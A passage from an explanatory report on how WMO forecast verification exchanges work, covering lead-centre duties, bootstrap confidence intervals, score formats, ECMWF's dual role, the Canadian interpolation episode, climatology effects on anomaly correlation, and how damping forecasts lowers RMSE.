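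WMO requires lead centres to monitor the data they receive and to consult the sender if any are missing or look suspect. It does not define "suspect", set a deadline for the sender's reply, or explicitly authorise lead centres to correct scores themselves.

In the wave exchange, staff had to resolve 10 to 15 data issues a month, according to *WMO Lead Centre for Wave Forecast Verification established at ECMWF*, by Haiden, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues. Fourteen centres were sending data regularly in October 2019, so this was about one issue per centre per month. The most common issue was an incomplete or corrupted transfer, usually after a fault or a technical change at the sending centre. Wave centres send whole forecast fields, which are much larger than files of scores, so the rate may be lower in the other exchanges.

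### Charts and yearly statements

Lead centres must keep an archive long enough to show trends, and they must publish up-to-date charts. By May 2012, according to WMO, users of ECMWF's test site could choose a region, score and variable, show or hide individual centres, and click on a curve to read its values. Only members of the coordination group had accounts at first, and they recommended opening the site to all WMO members.

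The ensemble site has monthly reports from the centres and charts that the lead centre draws from them. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System* notes that some centres' results are still unavailable, so readers can't judge a centre's forecasts by its absence from a chart. The centres own the reports they send, which may limit how others can use the numbers.

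A centre's scores can improve suddenly because its model got better, or because the scoring or the list of stations changed. To help readers tell these apart, WMO requires each centre to tell the lead centre once a year how it applies the scoring rules. The centre must confirm any changes, including the switch to the new station list, and report changes to its model. It must also keep a public description of the model up to date, including the grid spacing, the number of levels, the method for making the analysis and the date the current version went into use. Readers can compare that date with the date of the improvement.

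The centres write these statements themselves, and WMO does not require anyone to inspect their scoring software. Centres may also need reminders to send the statements. When the coordination group drew up its table of progress in 2012, it had to ask the WMO secretariat to send the table to the centres so that they could fill in the missing entries.

### Confidence intervals from blocks of days

A monthly score depends on the weather of about thirty days, so if one centre has an error of 24 metres and another 25, the gap may be luck. WMO has the lead centre for single forecasts calculate confidence intervals, but only if centres send daily scores, because a monthly average does not show how much the score varied from day to day.

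The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume a normal or binomial distribution, which most verification scores don't follow. WMO suggests the bootstrap instead. It estimates the effect of luck by building many artificial months out of days that really happened. A simple version for a 30-day month has four steps:

1. Divide the month into ten blocks of three successive days.
2. Draw ten blocks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some blocks will come up several times and others not at all.
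3. Calculate the monthly score from the thirty days drawn, using the normal averaging rule for that score.
4. Repeat this many times, sort the results, and take the values 5 and 95 per cent of the way up the list as the ends of the interval.

The blocks are necessary because errors on successive days are correlated, since a weather pattern that is hard to forecast often lasts for several days. As an extreme case, suppose that errors come in three-day spells, with the same value on all three days. The month then contains thirty daily scores but only ten independent ones. If the daily mean error has a standard deviation of 6 metres, drawing single days gives an interval of about ±1.8 metres around the monthly mean. Drawing blocks gives about ±3.1 metres, the correct width for ten independent values. The interval from single days is too narrow, so a centre using it could easily mistake a lucky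 month for an improvement.

WMO bases the three-day block length on a calculation of how strongly forecasts on successive days are correlated. It also notes that correlation is a particular problem at longer forecast ranges. Three days may therefore be too short for ten-day forecasts, or for a month in which one weather pattern persists for a week or more, and the interval would then be too narrow. A single month also provides only ten blocks to draw from, so its interval is a rough guide.

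To compare two centres, the lead centre should resample the daily differences between their errors, because the centres' separate intervals can overlap even when one centre is consistently better. If centre A's error were 2 metres smaller than centre B's on every day of the month, each centre's interval might still be 6 metres wide, because both do worse in difficult weather, and the two would overlap. But A would be ahead by 2 metres in every artificial month, provided that the lead centre drew the same days for both.

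The surface files contain only monthly results for each station, so the lead centre can't apply this method to them.

### Who makes the rules and what happens to a centre that breaks them

A standing committee responsible for WIPPS and an expert team on operational forecasting systems, both within INFCOM, propose changes to the rules for single forecasts and ensembles. INFCOM then makes a recommendation, and either Congress or the WMO Executive Council decides. For waves, a marine committee from WMO's commission for services can also propose changes. For tropical cyclones, the research groups JWGFVR and WGNE can do so. Congress or the Executive Council also appoints lead centres on INFCOM's recommendation.

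The expert team that helps propose the rules also monitors whether centres follow them, and reports to the standing committee and to INFCOM. The advantage is that the monitors understand the rules. But if the team's members come mainly from the forecasting centres, as those of the 2008–2012 coordination group did, they are checking their own employers and close colleagues.

The only formal sanction concerns a centre's designation, the official status under which it carries out a task for WIPPS. A designated centre that does not meet the mandatory minimum must report this to the WMO secretariat and publish the information on a website. If the case reaches Congress or the Executive Council, that body must reconsider the designation, but the rule does not require withdrawal and contains no milder penalty, such as a formal warning. A centre that lost its designation would lose standing but could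 go on producing forecasts.

A centre that breaks the rule could therefore have its designation reconsidered, but only if it reports itself or the expert team presses the matter. That would also be a drastic response to a few months of missing scores. The gaps on the Japanese site suggest that a centre can fail to supply results without being forced to, although some of the missing centres may not have joined yet. Centres probably comply mainly for the same reasons they joined, which are that they find one another's scores useful and would be embarrassed to be absent.

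### Finished scores, counts or forecast fields

The exchanges differ in how much of the scoring each centre does itself.

| Exchange | What a centre sends | Who computes the scores | What the forecasts are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper air | Finished scores for each area | The centre | Its own analysis; radiosondes |
| Surface weather | Error scores and counts for each station | The centre; users combine stations | Surface stations |
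| Ensembles | Finished scores and reliability tables | The centre; the lead centre for probabilities of events | The centre's own analysis; for rain, stations or a short forecast |
| Waves | Forecast fields | The lead centre | Buoys and platforms |
| Tropical cyclones | Forecast fields | The lead centre | Storm tracks reconstructed afterwards |

Finished scores take up the least space. For the 500 hPa height, a centre's 800 daily scores replace forecasts that would take 580,800 numbers on the common grid. But finished scores are hard to reuse. If WMO wants a new region or a new kind of score, every centre has to change its software, and the revision approved in 2011 took about four years. A reader also cannot recover the forecasts from a score to check whether the centre calculated it correctly.

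WMO already requires designated centres to share heights, temperatures and winds on a half-degree grid, twice a day and up to six days ahead, so a lead centre could score at least the first six days itself. Secrecy therefore does not seem to be the reason centres still exchange finished scores. The practice began when large fields were much harder to move, and habit may explain much of why it continues.

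#### Counts for each station

Surface files contain finished error scores and, for rain, wind speed and cloud, also contingency tables, which count hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for a yes-or-no event. An older version of ECMWF's format page gives an example for a station in Prague in October 2014. The event is at least 5 mm of rain in 24 hours, and the counts for one-day forecasts are 1/16/12/2, meaning 1 false alarm, 16 correct rejections, 12 hits and 2 misses. The threat score, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, is 12/15, or 0.80. Many textbooks list hits first, then false alarms, misses and correct rejections. A reader who assumed that order would get 0.03, so ECMWF puts a warning next to the table.

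Counts matter most when a user combines stations. Suppose one station has 8 hits, 2 false alarms and 2 misses, and another has 1 hit, 3 false alarms and 4 misses. Their threat scores are 8/12 = 0.67 and 1/8 = 0.13, which average 0.40. Adding the counts first gives 9 hits, 5 false alarms and 6 misses, for a threat score of 9/20 = 0.45. This pooled score is higher because it gives more weight to the first station, which had more cases. A user who received only the two stations' scores could not calculate it.

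For rare events, averaging the scores may be impossible. WMO's highest threshold for rain is 50 mm a day, which many stations don't reach in a typical month. If no centre forecasts it and it doesn't happen, the threat score is zero divided by zero. In a pooled table, the station adds nothing to the hits, misses or false alarms. The user can also calculate other scores from the same counts. In the two-station example, the forecasts correctly predicted 9 of the 15 events, a hit rate of 60 per cent. They predicted 14 events in total, one fewer than occurred.

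The error scores can also be combined, because each is labelled with its number of observations. If one station has an RMSE of 2 degrees from 30 observations and another has 4 degrees from 15, the pooled RMSE is the square root of (30 × 4 + 15 × 16)/45, or about 2.8 degrees.

This lets users choose which stations to include. Centres may use different stations, as long as each station has data for at least 90 per cent of the period, and users comparing several centres can keep only the stations that all of them scored. Nobody therefore has to maintain a common station list like the one the upper-air exchange uses. WMO advises users to combine stations with similar climates, because 50 mm of rain is routine in some places and a disaster in others.

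Counts also let outsiders check the data. In the Prague example, the hits and misses for one-day forecasts add up to 14 rainy days. ECMWF's table for two-day forecasts at the same station has 11 hits and 4 misses, which makes 15. Both tables cover all 31 days of October, so they should have the same number of rainy days. ECMWF probably invented the figures to illustrate the format, but in a real file the mismatch would reveal an error. A lead centre could make the same check between two centres that scored the same station.

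The counts can be used to calculate scores only at the thresholds of 1, 10 and 50 mm, not at others such as 20 mm. They also don't show on which days the forecasts were wrong.

#### Reliability tables for ensembles

Ensemble centres send some finished scores, including the error of the average of all members, the spread of the members, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS measures the error of a whole probability distribution. For a single forecast it equals the absolute error, so it can compare single forecasts with ensembles on one scale. WMO therefore encourages centres to submit it for their single forecasts too.

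For the probabilities of particular events, such as more than 10 mm of rain, centres send reliability tables. These sort the forecasts by the probability given and count how often the event followed. An invented table for 100 forecasts might look like this:

| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Times the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 |
| 90% | 20 | 16 |

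The lead centre can calculate several scores from this table, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The ensemble's Brier score is 0.138. Always forecasting the long-term frequency (climatology), assumed to be 30 per cent, would score 0.21. The Brier skill score is 1 − 0.138/0.21 = 0.34, where 0 means no better than climatology and 1 is perfect. The table also shows that the ensemble was overconfident, as events forecast at 90 per cent happened only 80 per cent of the time.

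A user who took precautions whenever the forecast probability was at least 50 per cent would have been ready for 24 of the 30 events, and would have acted needlessly on 16 of the 70 other occasions. The lead centre can repeat this calculation for different probabilities to draw a curve of hits against false alarms, and to estimate how much the forecasts are worth to users with different costs of protection. The CRPS depends on the whole distribution, not just a few thresholds, so each centre has to calculate it before sending its results.

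WMO is inconsistent about whether the tables are compulsory. It lists them as recommended in its summary of the ensemble scores, but uses the word "shall" in the detailed instructions.

#### Forecast fields for waves and cyclones

For waves, the lead centre, ECMWF, does all the scoring. According to WMO's *Wave Forecast Verification*, centres have routinely compared wave forecasts since 1995 to check the quality of products for uses such as ship routing and safety at sea. The centres send ECMWF their forecast fields of wave height, period and direction, and of the wind that drives the waves. According to Haiden and colleagues, ECMWF compares these with measurements from about 400 buoys and platforms, most near coasts. One of the scores is the scatter index, which divides the random part of the error by the average observed value, so a random error of 0.4 metres where waves average 2 metres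 gives an index of 0.2.

ECMWF can add a new score or a new set of observations without asking any other centre to change its software. For example, Haiden and colleagues say they could consider using drifting buoys only because they receive fields rather than scores. This design moves the effort from many centres to one. Haiden and colleagues expect it to be more sustainable than exchanging scores, but they say the number of data problems has to fall if the lead centre is to keep up its work. ECMWF even had to help some centres convert their data into the standard format.

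Cyclone forecasts go to the lead centre only once a year. WMO requires at least the sea-level pressure from forecasts that start at 1200 UTC. The lead centre finds each storm in the forecast and estimates the position and pressure of its centre from the nearest grid point and the four points around it. It compares these with the best track, a reconstruction of the storm's path that a regional centre makes afterwards. It calculates how many storms the forecast contained, how far they were from their best-track positions, and whether they moved too fast or too far to one side.

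Using one method to find the storms makes the results fairer. A weak storm can be hard to locate, and if each centre used its own method, one could lose track of the most difficult storms and so get a smaller average error. The comparison of central pressure is less fair, because centres may send fields on a 1.5-degree grid or a finer one. On the coarser grid, the lowest pressure will often lie between two points, so a centre that sends finer fields will probably score better even with an identical model.

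Fields therefore offer the most flexibility and avoid the problem of centres scoring their own forecasts, but they are the hardest to move, store and repair. They also require everyone to trust the lead centre's scoring. Counts are a good compromise for yes-or-no events because they are compact and can be checked. For upper-air forecasts, an outside service could use the half-degree fields that centres already share to recalculate some of the finished scores and compare them with the official ones. WMO makes a similar recommendation, that centres receiving others' products should score them for suitable areas and return the results to the producers.

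### ECMWF as lead centre and competitor

ECMWF runs three of these five exchanges, for the upper air, surface weather and waves, and also takes part in them. ECMWF's *Working with the WMO* lists it as a global forecasting centre and as lead centre for single forecasts, for waves and for monitoring upper-air observations. The monitoring role probably includes drawing up the radiosonde list that all centres use. ECMWF also supplies the common climatology, and the official formulas are on its website rather than in the manual, where changing them would need a vote.

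ECMWF cares about its results in the exchange, and its evaluation report has a section that compares them with other centres'. Haiden and colleagues say that the lead-centre role lets ECMWF see immediately where its wave forecasts are weaker than others'. The other centres wait longer, because ECMWF updates the wave data every month but publishes new scores only every three months.

This arrangement can cause a bias even if nobody cheats. Suppose ECMWF and another centre both submit surprisingly good scores in the same month. ECMWF's staff may know of a recent improvement that would explain their own result, and so query only the other centre. An error in ECMWF's favour would then go uncorrected for longer than an error in the other centre's favour.

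The risk is fairly small for upper-air and surface scores, because each centre calculates its own and can see at once if a chart shows different numbers. ECMWF can influence which scores get queried and which charts visitors see first, but it can't change a competitor's result unnoticed. The Japan Meteorological Agency is in charge of ensemble scores, and ECMWF is an ordinary participant.

The risk is greater for waves, because ECMWF chooses the observations, screens them and calculates every centre's scores. If it used its own wave model to identify faulty buoys, it would tend to discard the readings where that model was most wrong. WMO requires the lead centre to give access to the observations and recommends that it share its scoring software. With both, another centre can check its own scores. To check the ranking, it would also need the other centres' forecasts, but WMO only requires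 the lead centre to share the statistics calculated from them.

A second centre could remove most of the doubt by scoring the same wave fields independently, perhaps for one month a year. Handing the whole task to a neutral body would be harder. ECMWF had more than 20 years of experience verifying and comparing wave forecasts when it took on the role, and most organisations with comparable experience are its competitors.

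## Why the same rules still gave scores that could not be compared

If the exchange began in 1992, the centres had scored their upper-air forecasts under common rules for about seventeen years before WMO's coordination group reviewed how the centres applied those rules. According to WMO's *Documentation Plan* (2009), the group held its first meeting in Reading on 24–26 November 2009, and its agenda put a review of the existing rules ahead of any new ones.

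Some centres broke the rules by scoring their forecasts against an outdated list of radiosonde stations. Scores could also differ when every centre believed it was following the rules. Richardson and Mittermaier report that the centres used different methods to convert their fields to the common grid (then 2.5 degrees). The centres also had no common climatology, and their quality control removed different stations from the list. In November 2010, CBS agreed that the rules needed clearer specifications (WMO, *Final Report*, 2011).

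### Different stations from the same list

ECMWF tested how an outdated station list affected the scores of its own forecasts for June–August 2008. It calculated the RMSE of the 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere and the 850 hPa wind over Europe, once with the 2008 list and once with the 2000 list. For the wind, it also calculated the RMSE with the 2008 list and a different way of interpolating the forecasts to the stations. The forecasts were the same each time, so any difference came from the scoring. Richardson and Mittermaier plotted the results as curves but did not state the size of the differences.

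An invented example shows how much leaving out stations could change a score. Suppose a list has 100 stations. The RMSE is 20 metres at 80 of them and 40 metres at the other 20, which are in a stormy region. Over all 100 stations, the RMSE is 25.3 metres. If a centre leaves out half of the stormy stations, its RMSE improves by about 9 per cent, to 23.1 metres, even though its forecasts are the same.

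Even with an up-to-date list, a centre's quality control can leave out stations. The 2003 survey for WGNE describes the usual procedure, in which a centre first rejects readings with impossible values or the wrong units, then compares the rest with its own model. When a reading differs greatly from the model, the centre checks nearby stations and discards the reading if none of them has a similar one. The survey warned that this involves a good deal of trial and error and could cause large differences between centres' results. The risk is probably greatest in remote regions. If the model is badly wrong around an isolated station, there may be no neighbour to confirm a correct reading, so the centre could discard it and leave the model's error out of the score.

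The coordination group tried to measure the effect. The Canadian, Japanese and British centres and ECMWF exchanged lists of the stations they had actually used over five days, and the Japan Meteorological Agency studied the consequences. According to WMO's *Final Report* (2012), the group decided it needed longer periods to reach a conclusion. It recommended at least a month in summer and a month in winter, preferably July 2012 and January 2013, and asked the centres to exchange daily scores along with the lists.

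### How a better Canadian model got worse scores

In its evaluation report for 2006–2007, ECMWF compared the centres' errors for the 850 hPa wind in the tropics. It noted that the American centre had improved at short range, while the Canadian errors had increased. The Canadian centre traced the increase to the end of October 2006, when it introduced a new global model that reduced the grid spacing from 0.9 degrees (about 100 kilometres) to 33 kilometres.

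Tom Robinson described the investigation in the Canadian Meteorological Centre's *Interpolation of NWP fields to WMO verification grid*. The results depended on what the forecasts were compared with. Against the centre's own analysis, errors had also grown for winds up to 500 hPa outside the tropics, and for low-level temperatures in the tropics and the southern extratropics, although heights had improved. Against radiosondes, the new model's heights and temperatures were better than the old model's, and its winds were about as good. Robinson concluded that the new model was much better overall and that the problem was how the centre interpolated its fields to the 2.5-degree grid.

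The centre used bi-cubic interpolation, which normally fits a smooth surface through the 16 nearest model points. In the old model, those points covered an area larger than a cell of the common grid, but the new model had about 70 points in each cell near the equator, and the interpolation did not use most of them. A small feature near a common grid point, such as wind deflected by a mountain, could therefore determine the value for an area 278 kilometres across. The centre interpolated both the forecast and the analysis this way, so both sides of the comparison contained these unrepresentative values.

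Suppose a forecast has a large-scale wind error of 2 metres per second. Small features add a random error of 1 metre per second to the forecast and, independently, another 1 metre per second to the analysis. If the interpolation keeps these features in full, the RMSE is √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.4 metres per second. Averaging over about 70 points would remove nearly all of this random error, as long as it varied independently from point to point, and reduce the RMSE to about 2. Heights did not have this problem because they vary smoothly from place to place.

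The old WMO rule may have discouraged the Canadian centre from averaging, because it required that interpolation, as far as possible, "not involve multiple steps or explicit smoothing". The centre considered removing the small scales with a spectral method, but judged this too complex for a model that stores its fields on grid points. It chose instead to average the model values within each cell of the common grid, as the British Met Office already did. Robinson argued that this did not "unduly" violate the rule. British and Canadian scores had therefore come from different methods under the same rule, and the difference mattered more once the Canadian model had a finer grid. Two centres' scores can therefore stop being comparable even if neither centre changes its scoring software.

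The Canadian Meteorological Centre tested the new method on every required field for one month. Temperature and wind errors fell at all levels and in all regions, while height errors hardly changed. The reduction was larger for wind than for temperature, and it was largest at 850 hPa, where mountains and other terrain create the most small-scale detail. The percentage reduction generally shrank at longer lead times but was still present after ten days.

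Interpolation explains only part of the increase in errors. When the centre recalculated its tropical wind scores with averaging, the errors still rose after the new model came in, but by much less. Some of the remaining increase may come from a real weakness of the new model in forecasting tropical winds.

The centre probably took more than two years to correct its scores. Robinson's paper is dated February 2008 and announces the change for March 2008, but its test month is October 2008. It also mentions a meeting on 10 February, which was a Sunday in 2008 and a Tuesday in 2009, so it was most likely written in 2009. For most of the time before the correction, readers of the exchanged scores had good reason to think that the Canadian wind forecasts had become much worse.

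### How an error in the climatology can raise the correlation

WMO's experts began to study how the choice of climatology affects scores in 1997, but more than ten years later the centres still had no common one. To show the effect, ECMWF scored three models' forecasts of 850 hPa temperature over the northern hemisphere for December 2007 to February 2008 twice, once with a climatology from the 1980s and once with one from a recent ECMWF reanalysis. Richardson and Mittermaier concluded that the choice can have a "large impact" on the scores.

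The table below shows why, using four equally weighted points and anomalies in degrees. In the last two columns, the centre uses a climatology that is 3 degrees too cold at points A and D and 3 degrees too warm at B and C.

| Point | Forecast anomaly | Analysed anomaly | Change due to climatology error | Forecast anomaly with error | Analysed anomaly with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | +3 | 5 | 5 |
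| B | −2 | 2 | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| C | 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| D | −2 | −2 | +3 | 1 | 1 |

With the right climatology, the products of the forecast and analysed anomalies are 4, −4, −4 and 4, which add up to 0. The correlation is therefore 0, and the forecast has no skill in placing warm and cold areas. With the wrong climatology, the products are 25, 5, 5 and 1, which add up to 36. The squared anomalies add up to 52 for both the forecast and the analysis, so the correlation is 36/52, or 0.69. That is above the 0.6 that forecasters usually treat as the minimum for a useful forecast.

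The mistake does not change the RMSE, which is 2.8 degrees with either climatology. The climatology cancels when the centre subtracts the analysis from the forecast, leaving differences of 0, −4, 4 and 0 degrees.

The correlation rises because the climatology error adds the same pattern to both the forecast anomalies and the analysis anomalies. An old climatology can do this if some parts of an area have warmed more than others since it was compiled, because the forecast and the analysis both show that warming as an anomaly. Uniform warming would have no effect, as the formula subtracts the mean anomaly over the area. An error can lower the correlation if it happens to cancel real anomalies, but an error pattern unrelated to the weather will usually raise it.

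The error in the four-point example is unrealistically large, but much smaller errors also matter. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, and the climatology error is unrelated to the real anomalies and has a tenth of their variance. The calculated correlation is then (0.6 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.64. If the correlation falls by 0.1 with each further day of lead time, the forecast seems to remain useful for about nine hours longer. A centre with an old climatology could therefore score higher than a centre with slightly better forecasts.

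The Japan Meteorological Agency also studied how a change of climatology affected its correlations. ECMWF compared the whole of the old and new procedures, including the grid, the smoothing and the time averaging. WMO mentions these studies but does not give their results, which the group wanted to publish in a joint paper. The group had planned the paper for early 2012, but by May it was still waiting for centres to collect at least a year of new scores.

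### What the 2011 revision fixed

The revision dealt with most of the problems directly, but it left two of them to further study.

| Cause of the difference | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Outdated station lists | ECMWF distributes the current list |
| Quality control that rejects different readings | None |
| Different methods of moving fields to the common grid | Prescribed method that keeps as much detail as the grid can hold, without extra smoothing; finer grid of 1.5 degrees |
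| Different methods of interpolating to stations | Nearest point of the model's own grid |
| Different climatologies | One climatology for all centres, from ERA-Interim |
| Different analyses | None |

The old rules already required centres to use the current list, so the remedy for outdated lists was mainly administrative. The group decided that ECMWF should keep the current and earlier lists on its server so that users could trace changes. The Canadian remedy for the interpolation problem became one of the two accepted methods, so the centres follow a common principle, but their calculations are not identical.

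The common climatology applies only to scores in the exchange. ECMWF's user guide, for example, defines anomaly correlations for its medium-range, sub-seasonal and seasonal forecasts with a different model climatology for each. These choices may be sensible for those products, but readers should not compare the resulting correlations with the exchanged ones.

Quality control was harder to standardise, and the revision still allowed different centres to reject different readings. WMO now recommends separate scores for each station, and these let users work around the problem.

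Because each centre verifies its forecasts against its own analysis, two centres can get different scores for identical forecasts. Suppose both forecast a height of 5,512 metres where the true height is 5,500. Centre A's analysis is 5,506, because observations there are sparse and its model pulls the estimate upwards. Centre B's analysis is 5,500. A then reports an error of 6 metres and B an error of 12, so the centre with the worse analysis gets the better score. Such differences matter most for forecasts one or two days ahead, when forecast errors are still small. By day five, typical errors are several times larger, so a difference of 6 metres has much less effect.

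The British and Japanese centres studied how much the scores depended on the analysis. The group found their results very helpful for interpreting scores and wanted summaries on ECMWF's website. In 2011, Richardson and Mittermaier also planned tests with a set of analyses, to move away from using centres' own analyses. The main rules still do not include that change.

### How quickly the centres adopted the new rules

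In January 2011, the coordination group chose ECMWF and the British, Canadian and Japanese centres to go first. All four had members at the meeting. Under the timetable in WMO's report, ECMWF would supply the climatology by February and define a new file format by March. All four centres would start sending scores in that format by June, and would also keep sending the old files until at least December. The timetable was ambitious, because Congress had not yet approved the new rules.

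The group's table of May 2012 shows how far the centres had got almost a year after that deadline:

| Start of routine production in the new format | Centres |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | ECMWF |
| Expected in July or August 2012 | Japan, Russia, South Korea |
| Expected between autumn and December 2012 | Australia, Canada, France, India, United Kingdom, United States (civilian) |
| No date given | Brazil, China, Germany, United States (navy) |

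ECMWF was seven months late, although it had helped to write the rules. The Japanese centre expected to be thirteen months late and the British centre seventeen. These centres had volunteered people to revise the rules, so their delay seems more likely to have come from technical work and competing priorities than from opposition. The table does not show whether the four centres without a date had done no work, had done some, or had not replied.

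Progress was also uneven within centres. The Met Office had put off switching to the new climatology until May 2012, and the Russian centre had introduced the new rules for scores against analyses but not yet for those against radiosondes. Ten of the fourteen centres had access to the common climatology, but the Brazilian, Chinese, Indian and US Navy centres did not.

For a while, the reform could make scores harder to compare. In early 2012, ECMWF's new anomaly correlations and another centre's old ones would have been calculated with different climatologies on different grids. The plan to send both old and new files would have prevented this problem, as long as each centre calculated both sets of scores. A reader studying a trend across 2012 needs to know the month in which each centre switched, because a jump in that month may come from the change in scoring rather than from the model.

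It is unclear when the last of the fourteen centres completed the change, but the new rules became established enough to serve as a model for others. According to ECMWF, when a WMO task team began to draft rules for surface weather, it aimed to produce something similar to the 2012 upper-air procedures.

### How much to standardise

Some experts had argued years before the review that centres should not all have to use the same scores. In *Recommendations on the verification of local weather forecasts*, Nurmi (2003) advised ECMWF's member states on how to evaluate forecasts for their own countries. He wrote that making verifiers "slavishly follow" a fixed set of scores had proved difficult and undesirable. He preferred a general framework with common methods, and divided his recommended scores into a minimum set and a more ambitious one.

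One of Nurmi's examples shows what a short list of scores can miss. He took a year of ECMWF's three-day temperature forecasts for a place at 67°N, 27°E, in northern Finland. The mean error was −0.6 degrees, which suggests the forecasts were slightly too cold. But when he plotted each forecast against the observation, he found they tended to be too warm in the coldest weather and too cold in the warmest. A forecaster there needs to know this, especially before a severe frost.

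The survey for WGNE argued more broadly against relying on one verification system. It distinguished four purposes of verification: tracking progress over the years, choosing between two versions of a model, finding a model's faults, and comparing the value of two forecasting systems for a particular group of users. No one set of methods could be best for all four. For example, a user may want to keep a reading from a station in a narrow valley because people live there, while a model developer may want to leave it out because the model can't represent the valley.

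A fixed rule can also preserve a bad method. According to the survey, ECMWF's rain forecasts looked much better when researchers compared them with the average of all the gauges in a grid box rather than with the nearest station. The improvement was especially clear at the lowest threshold, 0.1 mm of rain in a day. A single gauge can stay dry while rain falls elsewhere in the box, so the old comparison had counted some reasonable forecasts as false alarms. If a standard had required the nearest station, centres would have had to keep publishing misleading scores. The Canadian centre faced a similar problem with the rule against explicit smoothing, a rule that did less harm when models had coarse grids.

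The main reply to these objections comes from Nurmi, who thought standardisation was fairly straightforward for large-scale fields that come directly from a model, at least compared with local forecasts. Every global model produces a 500 hPa height for the whole globe at midnight, and this height varies smoothly enough for a coarse grid to capture most of its pattern. For rain, however, the centres in the WGNE survey measured different things. China used 400 selected stations and daily totals, with thresholds from 0.1 to 100 mm. The British index for its regional model used 42 stations and six-hour totals, with thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm. Japan converted its gauge readings to averages over 80-kilometre squares. Nobody could compare the published scores from these systems without returning to the original forecasts and observations.

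The objections are therefore strongest for local forecasts and for finding out why a model fails. They are much weaker for the upper-air exchange, which serves mainly to compare centres and follow their progress. A centre can calculate the common scores and use any other methods it likes for its own work. The common rules may still preserve a bad method, and WMO can reduce that risk only by revising them from time to time. Each revision means more work for the centres and may interrupt the series of scores that shows their progress.

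Writing the surface rules meant settling many of the same questions under harder conditions. ECMWF studied three that the task team had left open: how to control the quality of observations, whether to correct temperatures for height, and whether to use the nearest grid point or the nearest one on land. The last choice matters on coasts, where the nearest point may lie in the sea and have much smaller temperature changes between day and night than the station. The best method can also depend on the variable. In 2012 the coordination group recommended the nearest grid point for rain and cloud but had not yet settled on a method for temperature or wind.

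## How scores can improve without better forecasts

Old station lists and mismatched climatologies distorted the exchanged scores by accident. But even a centre that follows every WMO rule and makes no mistakes can improve its scores without forecasting better. It can damp its forecasts, make its analysis rely more heavily on its own model, publicise only its best results, or tune the model to the variables in the exchange. Centres sometimes do these things for good scientific reasons, so such an improvement does not prove bad faith.

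### Why smoother forecasts have smaller errors

Suppose that a centre's forecasts have no mean error. Let $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies (the forecast activity), $\sigma_v$ the standard deviation of the analysed anomalies, and $r$ the anomaly correlation. The mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE, is the average of $(f'-v')^2$. When we multiply out the square, the average of $f'^2$ is $\sigma_f^2$, the average of $v'^2$ is $\sigma_v^2$, and the average of $f'v'$ is $r\sigma_f\sigma_v$ by the definition of a correlation. Therefore

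$$MSE = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_v^2 - 2r\sigma_f\sigma_v = (\sigma_f - r\sigma_v)^2 + (1-r^2)\,\sigma_v^2$$

If the centre multiplies all its forecast anomalies by the same number, $r$ stays the same and only the first term of the last expression changes. The error is smallest when that term is zero, which happens when $\sigma_f = r\sigma_v$. The forecast with the smallest error therefore varies less than the real atmosphere unless the correlation is perfect. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum to explain why machine-learned weather models trained to minimise the MSE produce smooth forecasts.

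A forecast with realistic variability and an anomaly correlation of 0.6 has an MSE of $0.80\sigma_v^2$. If the centre multiplies every anomaly by 0.6, so that a forecast of 100 metres below normal becomes 60 metres below normal, the MSE falls to $0.64\sigma_v^2$ and the RMSE by about 11 per cent, but the anomaly correlation does not change.

Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, propose a way to expose this. They split the error into two parts whose squares add up to the MSE. The information error, $|\sigma_v - r\sigma_f|$, measures how far the forecast falls short of the real anomalies or overshoots them. The noise error, $\sigma_f\sqrt{1-r^2}$, measures the part of the forecast that has nothing to do with the real anomalies. In units of $\sigma_v$, the example looks like this:

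| | Realistic variability | Anomalies multiplied by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Anomaly correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Information error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Noise error | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Damping removes a lot of noise, but also some of the signal. Bonavita and Geer argue that a lower RMSE indicates a better forecast only if the information error has not risen, and that monitoring the information error would discourage "possible gaming of RMSE". A centre could also game the information error by exaggerating its forecast anomalies. Dividing them by 0.6 would reduce the information error to zero but raise the RMSE to 1.33, so a reader who looks at both numbers would notice.

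The gain from damping is smaller for more accurate forecasts. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) gives typical values for six-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height in the northern extratropics: an activity of 94 metres and a correlation of 0.83. With these values, the formula gives an RMSE of 54.8 metres at full activity and 52.4 metres with the best damping. According to Thorpe, 1.7 metres of RMSE corresponded to about one percentage point of correlation, and ECMWF's correlation had been rising by about 7.5 points a decade. Damping could therefore have reduced the RMSE by 2.4 metres, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress.

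At the longest ranges, when the correlation reaches zero, a forecast with realistic variability has an RMSE of $1.41\sigma_v$, compared with $\sigma_v$ for one that just repeats the climatology. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* also notes that the errors of a realistic forecast eventually level off well above those of the climatological average.

Uniform damping does not change the anomaly correlation, but selective smoothing can raise it. Suppose that large weather systems account for 90 per cent of the variance and the model forecasts them with a correlation of 0.9. Small systems account for the other 10 per cent, and the model places them at random. The overall correlation is 0.81. If the centre filters out the small systems, the correlation rises to 0.85, and the MSE falls from $0.38\sigma_v^2$ to $0.28\sigma_v^2$. Averaging an ensemble improves the scores in a similar way, because it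 removes the features on which the members disagree. Bonavita and Geer note that the ensemble mean does better on both scores mainly because it has less noise, and that it contains less information than a single forecast.

Smoothed forecasts are sometimes more useful. If a ten-day forecast puts a city 10 degrees above normal, and such forecasts have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, the best single guess is 4 degrees above normal. An electricity company would do better to plan for 4 than for 10. ECMWF therefore calls low activity "bad" in a weather model but "good" in forecasts that a centre has later adjusted for users. If the model itself smooths the weather, forecasters can't see storms at full strength, and nobody can restore the missing detail later.

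### Why a misplaced storm counts twice

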